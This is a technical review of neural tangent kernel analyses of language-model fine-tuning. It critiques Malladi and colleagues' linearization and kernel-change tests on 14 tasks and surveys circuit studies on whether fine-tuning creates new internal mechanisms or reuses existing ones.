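Malladi and colleagues applied two tests, one of linearity and one of change in the kernel, to RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned on 14 tasks. On most tasks where kernel regression fell well short of fine-tuning, fine-tuning also failed the linearity test. Only TREC combined a large gap between the two methods with a large measured change in the kernel. Both tests need the fine-tuned weights, so they can only be used to check a forecast after fine-tuning. They also concern only tangent features.

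### Two tests of a fine-tuned model

The linearization test checks whether the pretrained gradients can account for what fine-tuning achieved. It takes the fine-tuned weights θ_FT and inserts them into the linearized model:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ_FT − θ₀⟩

A run passes if the linearized model improves on the pretrained model by at least half as much as fine-tuning does. On CR, SGD fine-tuning raises accuracy from 86.2% to 94.3%, so the linearized model must reach about 90.3% to pass.

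Kernel regression also uses the linearized model, but it looks for the weights that suit that model best. The linearization test uses the weights that real fine-tuning reached. For SGD, adding up the steps shows how the two differ:

```
fine-tuned model:    change at x ≈ −η Σₜ χₜ ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), ∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁)⟩
linearization test:  change at x = −η Σₜ χₜ ⟨∇f(x; θ₀),   ∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁)⟩
kernel regression:   change at x =    Σᵢ αᵢ ⟨∇f(x; θ₀),   ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)⟩
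```

If the gradients change during training, the linearization test pairs the initial gradient at x with later gradients at the training examples. It can then fail on a task that kernel regression solves. In the two-input model f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, learning y = x₂ moves a₁ and b₁ from 1 to 0 and a₂ and b₂ from 0.1 to 1. At these final weights, the model linearized around its initial weights computes −x₁ + 0.19x₂, which is badly wrong. Kernel regression can still recover y = x₂ exactly from two noise-free examples.

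The fixed-features test compares the kernel on held-out inputs before and after fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues average the relative distance between each entry's two values, and count the features as fixed if the average is below 2.0. This threshold is lenient because entries must change by an average of twice their original size to reach it, as they would if they all tripled. If every entry fell to zero, the average would be only 1.0, so a kernel can't fail the test by shrinking.

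Malladi and colleagues' formal definition is much stricter. It requires that, for every weight matrix, the squared change in the gradient becomes negligible relative to the largest initial squared gradient as the network gets wider. The kernel contains only inner products of gradients, summed over all the matrices, so it can stay the same while the gradients change. For a hidden unit with input weight 1 and output weight 0.5, swapping the two weights changes the gradient from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5) but leaves the kernel's weight on that input at 1.25.

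They chose both thresholds by hand, as they did the 90% rule for the kernel fit.

### The gap and the two outcomes

The table shows prompt-based fine-tuning with SGD, ordered by the gap at 64 examples per class. "Linear" is the number of training sets, out of five, on which fine-tuning passed the linearization test.

| Task | Gap, 16 | Kernel change, 16 | Linear, 16 | Gap, 64 | Kernel change, 64 | Linear, 64 |
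|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 24.3 | 2.87 | 0 | 15.4 | 9.63 | 0 |
| SNLI | 7.9 | 0.58 | 3 | 11.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| MNLI | 6.2 | 1.26 | 4 | 8.3 | 1.62 | 0 |
| QNLI | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| MPQA | 6.9 | 0.56 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 2 |
| MRPC | 0.5 | 0.65 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.41 | 2 |
| QQP | 3.9 | 0.79 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 3 |
| RTE | 0.0 | 0.40 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.04 | 3 |
| Subj | −0.1 | 0.60 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 3 |
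| AG News | 2.1 | 3.52 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.74 | 5 |
| CR | 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 5 |
| SST-2 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 5 |
| SST-5 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.97 | 4 |
| MR | −1.5 | 0.14 | 5 | −0.8 | 0.37 | 5 |

By the 90% rule, the average fit is poor on TREC, SNLI and MNLI at both training sizes. At 64 examples per class, the kernel change is above 2.0 on TREC and below it on the 11 tasks with a good fit, so fit and kernel change agree on 12 of 14 tasks. They disagree on SNLI and MNLI, where the fit is poor but the change is small. This is worse than predicting a small change on every task, which would be right on 13. At 16 examples per class, they also disagree on AG News, so they agree on 11 tasks, while the constant prediction would be right on 12.

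The individual runs give even less support for a link between a poor fit and a large kernel change. The fit is poor in 29 of the 140 SGD runs across both sizes. Ten of those 29 have a kernel change of 2.0 or more, all on TREC. The other 19 stay below 2.0, while three runs with a good fit exceed it. The link therefore depends on a single task.

Runs with a poor fit do, however, fail the linearization test more often than runs with a good fit. At 64 examples per class, 13 of the 14 poor-fit runs fail, compared with 18 of the 56 good-fit runs. At 16 examples per class, 9 of 15 poor-fit runs and 12 of 55 good-fit runs fail. With Adam at 64 examples per class, 13 of 16 poor-fit runs fail, compared with about a quarter of the others.

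The size of the gap is more informative than the 90% rule. At 64 examples per class, fine-tuning fails the linearization test on most training sets for all six tasks with a gap above three points, and passes it on most training sets for the eight tasks with a smaller gap. The three-point cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new tasks. Rank correlations don't depend on a cutoff, and the gap's correlation is 0.94 with the number of failed runs and 0.44 with the kernel change. At 16 examples per class, the two correlations are 0.73 and 0.60.

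Part of the link with linearization arises by construction, because when fine-tuning does unusually well on a task, the gap widens and the linearized model also has a larger improvement to match. The runs also aren't independent, since the five training sets for a task share a model and a prompt. The 14 poor-fit runs at 64 examples come from only four tasks.

### Where the summary and the results differ

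The run-by-run results in Malladi and colleagues' paper do not support their claim that linearization and fixed features both hold for all tasks the kernel can solve. On QNLI at 64 examples, the kernel solves the task on four of five training sets, but fine-tuning passes the linearization test on only two. The kernel fails on one of those two, so only one run meets every condition. On MPQA and MRPC, the kernel solves the task on all five training sets, and fine-tuning passes on two. AG News is an exception to the fixed-features claim, with an average change of 3.52 at 16 examples.

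They partly acknowledge this by describing linearization as weak on QNLI and RTE and by listing QNLI and MPQA among the tasks that consistently fall outside the kernel regime. Their count of eight tasks consistently inside it still looks too high, because only SST-2 and CR meet all the conditions in all 20 runs, which cover two training sizes and two optimizers.

### A large gap with little kernel change

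SNLI has the second-largest gap at 64 examples and fails the linearization test every time, yet its kernel change is only 0.75 and barely varies between training sets. Something else, such as poor tuning of the regression, could have caused the gap while the model's tangent features stayed nearly fixed. But that wouldn't explain the failed linearization test, which involves no regression.

Another explanation is that the features changed in a way that the average hides. The two-input model shows how. Take the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the task y = x₂, so that the labels are +1 and −1:

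```
before fine-tuning:   [ 2.02   1.98 ]      after:   [  2   −2 ]
                      [ 1.98   2.02 ]               [ −2    2 ]
```

The two inputs are nearly identical under the kernel before fine-tuning and opposites under the kernel afterwards. The diagonal entries changed by 1% and the off-diagonal entries by 201%, for an average relative distance of 1.01. This is below the 2.0 threshold, so the features count as fixed even though the two kernels are very different.

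This model would also produce a poor fit with regularized regression. Even a light penalty suppresses the direction that separates the two labels, because its eigenvalue in the initial kernel is 0.04, compared with 4 for the direction that the inputs share. SNLI could be a similar case, but the published averages can't confirm it, because a change of 0.75 could equally come from large changes in a few weak directions that matter for inference or from moderate changes everywhere.

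A third possibility is that the gradients changed direction but kept the same inner products, as in the hidden unit with swapped weights. The linearization test would then fail even though the kernel had not changed. But this would not explain the gap, because if the kernel stayed the same throughout training, each small SGD step would have the effect that the initial kernel predicts, and kernel regression should be able to match the result.

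### A large kernel change with little gap

AG News is the opposite case. Its 16-shot average of 3.52 has a standard deviation of 4.44, and four of the five training sets gave a change below 2.0. The five values add up to 17.6, so the fifth must be at least 9.6. This one unusual run pushed the average over the threshold. An outlier may also have inflated TREC's average change at 64 examples, which is 9.63 with a standard deviation of 13.36. Changes of about 3 on four training sets and 35 on the fifth would produce roughly these figures. But TREC's change is at least 2.0 on all ten training sets, so its classification does not depend on an outlier.

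AG News and TREC have the two largest average kernel changes at both training sizes and with both optimizers, so the large change on AG News isn't a fluke. It occurs even though the initial kernel was good enough to solve the task.

The results with Adam make this clearer. The table compares test accuracy at 64 examples per class, using the symmetric sign kernel for the regression:

| Task | Before training | Linearized model at the fine-tuned weights | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning |
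|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Subj | 54.6 | 78.9 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| AG News | 68.7 | 67.5 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 76.9 |
| TREC | 27.4 | 31.2 | 82.0 | 92.6 |

On AG News, regression on the initial gradients reaches 85.9%. Fine-tuning reaches 86.8%, but its weights give only 67.5% in the linearized model, slightly worse than no training. Fine-tuning therefore reached a different solution even though a nearly linear one was available. The same happens on a larger scale on TREC, where most of the improvement was possible without changing the gradients, but the linearized model at the fine-tuned weights recovers only 6% of it.

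Malladi and colleagues attribute the poor fit on AG News to the learning rate, since the linearized model is less accurate for larger steps. The optimizer clearly matters, because fine-tuning on AG News passes the linearization test in all ten runs with SGD but in three of ten with Adam.

The experiments don't directly test the learning-rate explanation. The search for Adam covered only three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00005. A direct test would fine-tune on AG News with a much smaller rate for more steps. If accuracy stayed near 87% and the linearized model matched it, the learning rate would be the cause. Either way, the case is a problem for forecasting, because the kernel fit depends on the task, the prompt and the pretrained weights, but whether the gradients change also depends on settings chosen later.

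### Growth and rotation

A large kernel change may be partly an increase in scale. If fine-tuning multiplies every kernel entry by ten, the relative distance between the old and new kernels is 9. Unregularized kernel regression still makes the same predictions with either kernel, because the factor cancels in K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹. The gradients are longer, but they point in the same directions and can be used to solve the same tasks.

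If the gradients mostly grew rather than changed direction, that might explain why AG News has a large kernel change under SGD and still passes the linearization test. The linearized model would underestimate how far each logit moves but would often still choose the right class. This is a guess, because the published results don't include a measure of gradient direction.

A network can also rotate its kernel first and enlarge it later. Kernel theorists call this silent alignment, because the kernel aligns with the task before the loss has fallen much. A small linear network shows the sequence. Let f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), start with a = w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0, and train with small gradient steps on y = x₂. The kernel's weight is a² + w₁² on x₁ and a² + w₂² on x₂:

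| Stage | a | w₂ | Output's coefficient on x₂ | Kernel's weight on x₁ | Kernel's weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Early | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the early stage, the output has covered 1% of the distance to the target, but the kernel already favors x₂ over x₁ by two to one. Its weights then grow a hundredfold in the same proportions. Since nearly all the growth comes after the proportions are set, comparing the first and last kernels would be misleading about when the features changed.

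The example relies on very small starting weights, which a pretrained model doesn't have, so fine-tuning may not follow this order. The example still shows why a researcher should compute the kernel at several points during training and measure its size and direction separately.

### Better measures of change

Cosine similarity is a simple way to measure direction. Treat the two kernel matrices as long vectors, multiply matching entries, add them up, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the kernel only grew. On the two inputs from the SNLI discussion, it gives the opposite ranking from relative distance:

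| What happens to the kernel | Average relative distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry triples | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| The model learns y = x₂ | 1.01 | 0.01 |

Small entries can also inflate relative distance. An entry that rises from 0.01 to 0.5 contributes 49 to the sum, so one such entry in a hundred adds 0.49 to the average. Kernels for several classes include entries that pair different logits, and some of those may be close to zero. TREC has six classes and AG News has four, which could raise their scores. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since SST-5 has five classes and its kernel change is below 1.

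The symmetric sign kernel uses only the signs of gradients, so it does not change when gradients grow without changing sign. In the two-input model, learning y = x₂ never changes the sign of any weight, so this kernel stays the same while the SGD kernel's weight on x₂ grows a hundredfold. This may be why TREC's change is only 1.38 with Adam at 64 examples. Only one of the 140 Adam runs exceeded the 2.0 threshold, so the fixed-features test can hardly distinguish between tasks under Adam.

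None of these measures shows whether the model needed the change. Geiger and colleagues have a design that could. They trained image classifiers of the form

F(x) = α[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)]

and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. A large α keeps training lazy, as in the scaling of Chizat and colleagues, and a small α lets the kernel change. The boundary between the two regimes lies where α is proportional to 1/√h, with h the network's width. At the lazy end, test error converges to the error of a model trained with its kernel frozen, which gives the scale a known reference point.

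In the feature-learning regime, they found that training stays linear for a time proportional to √h·α, after which the kernel starts to change significantly. The final change scales as (√h·α)^(−a), where a is below 2 and approaches 2 for deeper networks. Reducing √h·α tenfold can therefore increase the kernel change by a factor of up to about 100. The transition is continuous, so it has no natural cutoff such as 2.0.

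For fine-tuning, one could add the pretrained output back and train f(x; θ₀) + α[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)]. The initial error is then the same for every α, while the first and second derivatives grow in proportion to α, so the laziness criterion κ shrinks like 1/α. A researcher could raise α on SNLI and AG News, retuning the learning rate each time. If SNLI accuracy fell towards the kernel's 66% while AG News stayed near 87%, changing the model's tangent features would be helping on SNLI but not on AG News. The 14-task study observed only the feature change that occurred at the best learning rate.

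### Is language-model fine-tuning nearly linear?

Simon and colleagues view language-model fine-tuning as nearly linear. The 14-task study supports this view on only some tasks. With SGD, fine-tuning passes the linearization test in all 30 runs on SST-2, MR and CR.

It supports the general claim much less. Across all tasks, SGD fine-tuning passes in 49 of 70 runs at 16 examples per class and 39 of 70 at 64. On the six tasks that compare two sentences, passes fall from 19 of 30 to 10 of 30. Passing also requires only half of fine-tuning's improvement, a loose standard for "nearly linear".

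The fall matters because practical fine-tuning often uses far more than 64 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues also increased training steps with the number of examples, from 1,024 to 4,096 steps on a two-class task, so the results don't show whether the additional data or the longer training caused the fall. Simon and colleagues draw on other evidence too, so these results can't refute their view. But few-shot classification with a single model is a poor basis for extending that view to long training runs or to models that generate text.

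The claim is easier to defend if it is about single steps, because one can then describe a whole run by recomputing the kernel as the weights change. That may help explain training after the fact, but a forecast from the pretrained weights needs one kernel to stay valid for the entire run. On SNLI, MNLI and TREC at 64 examples per class, none of the 15 SGD runs passes even the lenient test for this.

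Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to have explicit limits, and they expect it to predict coarse averages better than individual cases. Near-linearity may reasonably describe the average few-shot classification task, but departures from it are more common on tasks with a larger kernel gap, which makes the gap useful to a forecaster.

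## Whether changed kernels mean new internal mechanisms

A changed kernel does not prove that fine-tuning created a new internal feature, because the kernel also changes when training strengthens an old one. A model can also learn new behavior while its kernel stays fixed. Evidence about mechanisms comes from examining the kernel's eigenvectors and from tracing circuits, the sets of attention heads and other components that carry out a behavior.

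### New behavior with a fixed kernel

In one task, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a small transformer, which can already count one letter in a string, to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differ by the same number q, so the model can get the right answer by keeping its old counter and adding q.

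Suppose the model's last step is f = cN + b, where N is the old count and only c and b are trainable. The gradient is (N, 1) for any values of c and b, so the kernel NN′ + 1 never changes. The output changes from N to N + q, which is new behavior on the fine-tuning data, but the model still uses the old counter to compute N.

Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. They could often restore the old behavior by pruning a few weights or neurons, or by briefly training on the old task. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities. But their experiments used small learning rates and models that already had a relevant capability, and both choices favor reuse.

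Reusing existing components can also produce larger gains. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied GPT2-Medium on a task about colored objects. Some components that were active when the model did a related task, identifying the right name in a sentence, were inactive in this one. Intervening to make the circuit act more like the one for names raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. Researchers made this change by hand, so the result shows what recombining components can achieve, but not whether gradient descent would find the same change with a fixed kernel.

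### Features that evolve in the kernel regime

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that feature learning can happen within the kernel regime. They use "features" to mean the activations h(x) of the last hidden layer, and in particular the inner product ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩ for two inputs. This differs from the tangent sense of the word, and also from the interpretability sense, because a change in an inner product need not correspond to anything identifiable.

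St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs changes during training with probability 1, even in the infinite-width limit, where each hidden unit stays at its initial value. This happens because small changes add up. At a finite width n, each unit's activation changes by an amount of order 1/√n. The product of a unit's changes on two inputs is then of order 1/n, and the sum of these products over all n units doesn't vanish as n grows.

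The change may still be small relative to the initial inner product. If each activation is of order 1, that product is of order n, so a change of order 1 becomes negligible as n grows. The result therefore meets the minimum requirement for feature learning reported by Simon and colleagues, which is that hidden activations change, but it doesn't show that the network represents anything new.

The accompanying experiment used a two-layer ReLU network trained on text. At a width of 10,000, the last hidden layer moved 4.9 from its initial activations, and the largest change in any single unit was 0.096. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.138. The single-unit change grew with width, but the theory requires it to shrink, so these networks may not have been in the regime that the proof covers.

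### A changed kernel with an old mechanism

In the two-input model, learning y = x₂ makes the kernel's weight on x₂ a hundred times larger, although the hidden unit for x₂ existed from the start. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (Shan and Bordelon, 2021) studies this effect more generally. It is called kernel alignment because the kernel comes to favor the function that the network is learning. In the paper's toy model, alignment occurs because the kernel evolves in a way that speeds up training.

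It is reasonable to treat changes in the kernel as a reflection of feature learning when the features are tangent features. But kernel alignment also occurs in deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, however long they train, so alignment in these networks can come only from reweighting the inputs.

In a nonlinear network, kernel alignment can accompany a new computation. *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* studies networks that learn to tell whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones. At first the networks fit their training data without generalizing, and the kernel's top eigenfunctions don't match the relevant bits. The eigenfunctions shift to those bits as the networks begin to generalize. Kernel alignment can therefore accompany either amplification or new computation, and telling them apart requires knowing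 what the model could already compute.

### Finding features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses the kernel to look for internal features directly. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix on a set of inputs assigns one number to each input. A feature such as "the next word is a verb" does too, so one can compare the two lists of numbers. For a group of features, Lin measures how much their span overlaps with the span of a group of eigenvectors.

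The 2025 version of this work tested toy networks. According to the accompanying post, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, sharp drops in the eigenvalues matched the number of features a small network could reconstruct and the total number in its data. The 2026 revision added a transformer and a pretrained language model.

One of the toy networks has a single hidden layer and learns to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. It is known to represent a and b as waves of different frequencies (Fourier features), then combine them into waves in a + b and waves in a − b, with the a − b waves canceling in the final answer. In the trained network, the kernel's eigenvalues drop sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors span the waves in a and b, and the next 56 span the waves in a + b and a − b. The overlap between this second group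 and the 28 waves in a + b was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random directions.

The first group matched the waves in a and b before any training. Lin traces this to a factor x · x′ in the kernel, which for these inputs counts how many of the two numbers a pair of problems has in common. This factor treats all 29 values alike, so waves are its natural eigenvectors. The second group aligned with the waves in a + b gradually during training, and fastest around when the network suddenly began to generalize.

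Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted from the initial kernel that the network would use Fourier features. The same result is also a reason for caution when forecasting new mechanisms, because the architecture and data alone can make an eigenvector match a feature before the network has learned anything. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

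The transformer learned the same task with only a few frequencies, which varied between runs. Lin analyzed the kernel of each weight matrix separately. In the main run, the top five eigenvectors for the output layer had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in a + b. In four other runs, the overlap rose with test accuracy:

| Test accuracy | Overlap with the waves in a + b, as % of the maximum |
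|---|---|
| 67.0% | 55 |
| 91.9% | 71 |
| 96.9% | 80 |
| 100% | 98.5 |

The alignment seems to reflect how well the network has learned the solution, though there are only four runs, and they also differ in their number of frequencies. But the gradients at this layer are just the final activations, so they add no further information. The eigenvectors are therefore those of an uncentered principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations.

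### Grammar in a language model

Lin's language model is Gemma-3-270M, which has 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The inputs were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the output weight matrix of the feed-forward block. She looked for the eigenvector that best matched each grammatical feature of the next word the model predicted. She chose each eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the other half.

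Each score below is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline is the best of the top 25 principal components of the activations at each layer.

| Feature of the predicted word | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Verb | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |
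| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Determiner | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The kernel won on 13 of 14 features. Counting three further random samples of passages, it won 49 of 55 comparisons.

The advantage may come from where the activations are taken rather than from the gradients. The activations in this kernel come from inside the feed-forward block, whereas the baseline uses those in the residual stream, the running sum that each block adds to. PCA on the activations inside the block would show how much the gradients contribute.

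These features also describe the word the model is about to predict, and the kernel is built from gradients of that prediction. It is less clear whether the method would find features further from the output, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. Lin notes that the results are correlational and that the model, sample and stories are small or simple. No experiment changed an eigenvector's direction inside the model to test whether its behavior would change.

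### Comparing eigenvectors before and after fine-tuning

Lin's Gemma analysis used a kernel at pretrained weights, where a forecast would also start, although Lin did not study fine-tuning. Repeating the analysis on the fine-tuned model would require the same inputs and comparable outputs. This is easiest when the model is fine-tuned with a prompt and keeps its pretrained output layer.

The computation is manageable. Lin finds the top k eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm, which never builds the full matrix and needs about 2k products of the kernel with a vector, or about 50 per layer for k = 25. Lin also avoids working with the huge vocabulary by computing gradients of the 640 final activations and then accounting for the output layer exactly. For 1,024 passages, this reduces each vector from 268 million entries to 655,360.

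Interpreting a difference between the two sets of eigenvectors is harder. On the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two-input model gives:

| | Eigenvalue of (1, 1) | Eigenvalue of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning y = x₂ | 4 | 0.04 |
| After | 0 | 4 |

The top eigenvector after fine-tuning has no overlap with the top eigenvector before, so comparing only these two would suggest a new feature. But the same direction was already present before fine-tuning, as a weaker eigenvector.

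Including every eigenvector in the comparison can make it impossible for any feature to count as new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the kernel matrix is positive definite, then for any error on the training set, some change in the parameters can correct it. The eigenvectors then span every possible labelling of those inputs, including random ones. The comparison therefore needs a threshold for when a weak direction counts as present, and the untrained copy of the network could supply one.

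Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right output. A similar check for new mechanisms would be to predict a direction in the fine-tuned model's activations from the pretrained model's activations, and test the prediction on held-out inputs. In the two-input model, the second hidden unit's output only grows in scale, so the prediction is perfect and the change is amplification. If no layer of the pretrained model allowed a good prediction, that would be evidence of a new mechanism. The readout would need enough data, since a flexible readout can fit a few hundred examples by chance.

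Even then, the fine-tuned model might not use the direction for the task. To show that it does, a researcher would have to remove the direction and check that accuracy falls, ideally by more than after removing a random direction of the same size.

### Circuits in base and fine-tuned models

Circuit studies include such interventions, and several compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), the task was to keep track of which object is in which of seven boxes. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, with all other heads disabled:

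| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The heads also had the same roles in every model, passing along the position of the correct box. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism rather than fundamentally altering it.

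The old circuit doesn't account for the whole improvement. Arithmetic training raised the model's accuracy by 16 points, but the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads were already in the network, so the search doesn't show whether they gained a new function or only became strong enough to detect.

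Llama-7B was already well above chance on this task. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) that reuse of existing mechanisms is more likely in such cases, and they chose arithmetic tasks on which the pretrained model does badly. During fine-tuning, most of each circuit's components (nodes) stayed the same, but the connections between them (edges) changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes, mainly in the middle layers. They describe the result as a new circuit.

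The turnover of edges may overstate the change. The method keeps the 5% of edges with the highest importance scores, so an existing connection can enter the circuit just by growing stronger. The "before" circuit also comes from a model that gets most of the answers wrong, so it can reproduce that model's outputs faithfully without being a mechanism for arithmetic. The turnover is still better evidence of reorganization than of simple amplification, because some edges left the circuit while others entered.

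*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes a clearer claim of new mechanisms. It examined models after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, and reports "reasoning heads" that have a negligible effect in the base model but become critical after training. It attributes the contrast with Prakash and colleagues' results to the task and the type of training.

Fine-tuning a model that performs poorly doesn't always create new mechanisms. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Most base models already followed hints in plain text, but in chat format most of them could barely answer the questions.

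After training on about 200 generic assistant examples, none with hints, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight attention heads that mattered in Meta's chat model accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches to the hinted answer. The new behavior therefore came largely from heads that the base model already used in another format. Gupta and colleagues claim only that later training doesn't build this circuit, because later training may still change these heads and other parts of the model.

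They also compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthened the effect of hints. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two models moved the effect in each model 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. Attention patterns also affect the gradients used to compute the kernel, so this kind of rerouting would probably change the kernel without creating a new circuit.

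*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) reports a similar result for training that makes models rely on evidence in the prompt. Two training methods that improved this behavior largely used the starting model's attention heads. Adding a single direction, estimated before training, to the starting model's activations recovered 35% of the larger of the two methods' gains, so most of that gain required something more.

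Circuit studies find reuse of existing mechanisms more often than wholesale replacement, and the strongest claims of new mechanisms come from studies of mathematical training. Counting studies can't settle whether fine-tuning creates new mechanisms, because their methods differ too much. For example, a head can count as "the same" because it is at the same place in the network, does the same job or has the same causal effect.

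Another approach compares features directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints of a model, to detect when features emerge, persist or disappear during pretraining. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott study the same kinds of change in a one-layer language model fine-tuned on children's stories or on Lua code. Such methods could test whether a large kernel change coincides with new features, although a feature that was too weak to detect before fine-tuning could look new.

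None of this work shows that anyone can predict a new mechanism from the pretrained weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that mechanisms located in a model's current weights are an inadequate guide to how later training will change the model. The kernel has an advantage here because it describes how the model's output responds to an update, though only to first order.

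### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that tests directly whether a poor eNTK fit predicts new internal mechanisms, which would require measuring both the fit and the circuits on the same task. Malladi and colleagues measured kernel fits on 14 tasks but did not compare circuits, and the circuit studies covered here did not compute kernel fits.

The arithmetic tasks of Wang, Hu and colleagues would be a good place to start, because fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy on them and changes the circuits. If kernel regression also solved those tasks, that would show that a circuit can change substantially even when the pretrained tangent features are sufficient. If it failed there but succeeded on tasks where the old circuit persists, the forecast would have its first direct support. The test would need several tasks of each kind, since difficulty alone could otherwise explain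 both the poor fit and the changed circuit.

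## Signals available before fine-tuning starts

The kernel gap closely tracks failures of the linearization test, but nobody can compute it before training because it includes the fine-tuned accuracy. With only the pretrained model and some labelled examples, a forecaster can compare the kernel fit with a reference score, measure how well the kernel aligns with the labels, or examine the kernel's eigenvalues. Researchers have mostly tested whether these signals predict loss or accuracy, rather than whether they predict changes in the model's features.

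### Comparing the fit with a known score

The kernel fit's accuracy can be compared with the accuracy required of the fine-tuned model. If the kernel fit is well below the requirement, fine-tuning will either miss it too or do something that kernel regression could not. Suppose the requirement is 75% with 64 examples per class. In the results of Malladi and colleagues, the SGD kernel reached only 65.5% on SNLI and 66.5% on RTE. Fine-tuning on SNLI reached 77.3% and failed the linearization test on all five training sets. Fine-tuning on RTE missed the requirement, with 68.9%, and passed the test on three of five sets. The comparison therefore forecasts a departure from kernel regression only if fine-tuning meets the requirement, and someone still has to guess whether it will.

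Another reference is the pretrained model's own accuracy on the task. The kernel fit minus this score is the improvement that the kernel predicts. For the ten tasks whose scores before training appear above, one can check how each quantity ranks the tasks against the number of SGD runs that failed the linearization test at 64 examples per class:

| Quantity | Needs fine-tuning? | Rank correlation with failed runs |
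|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | No | −0.92 |
| Kernel fit | No | −0.77 |
| Improvement the kernel predicts | No | 0.31 |
| Kernel gap | Yes | 0.97 |

The model's accuracy before fine-tuning predicts feature learning better than the kernel fit does, and measuring it requires no gradients. A kernel forecast is therefore worth computing only if it predicts better than this accuracy.

Ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and the three tasks that failed every time (TREC, SNLI and MNLI) all have at least three classes, which lowers the expected score of an untrained model. The comparison also leaves out SST-5, MR, MRPC and QQP. On all 14 tasks, the kernel fit's correlation weakens to −0.56, mostly because of SST-5. The kernel gets only 46.0% there, its lowest score on any task, but fine-tuning gets 45.8% and fails the linearization test only once. Including SST-5 would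 probably also make accuracy before training a weaker signal, since five-way grading of reviews is hard for any version of the model.

### Alignment with the labels

A kernel suits a task if inputs with the same label have similar gradients and inputs with different labels do not. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, the alignment is

yᵀKy = Σᵢⱼ yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖Σᵢ yᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)‖²

Alignment takes little compute in the last form, because one can sum the gradients, each multiplied by the sign of its label, and take the squared length of the result without building the kernel matrix.

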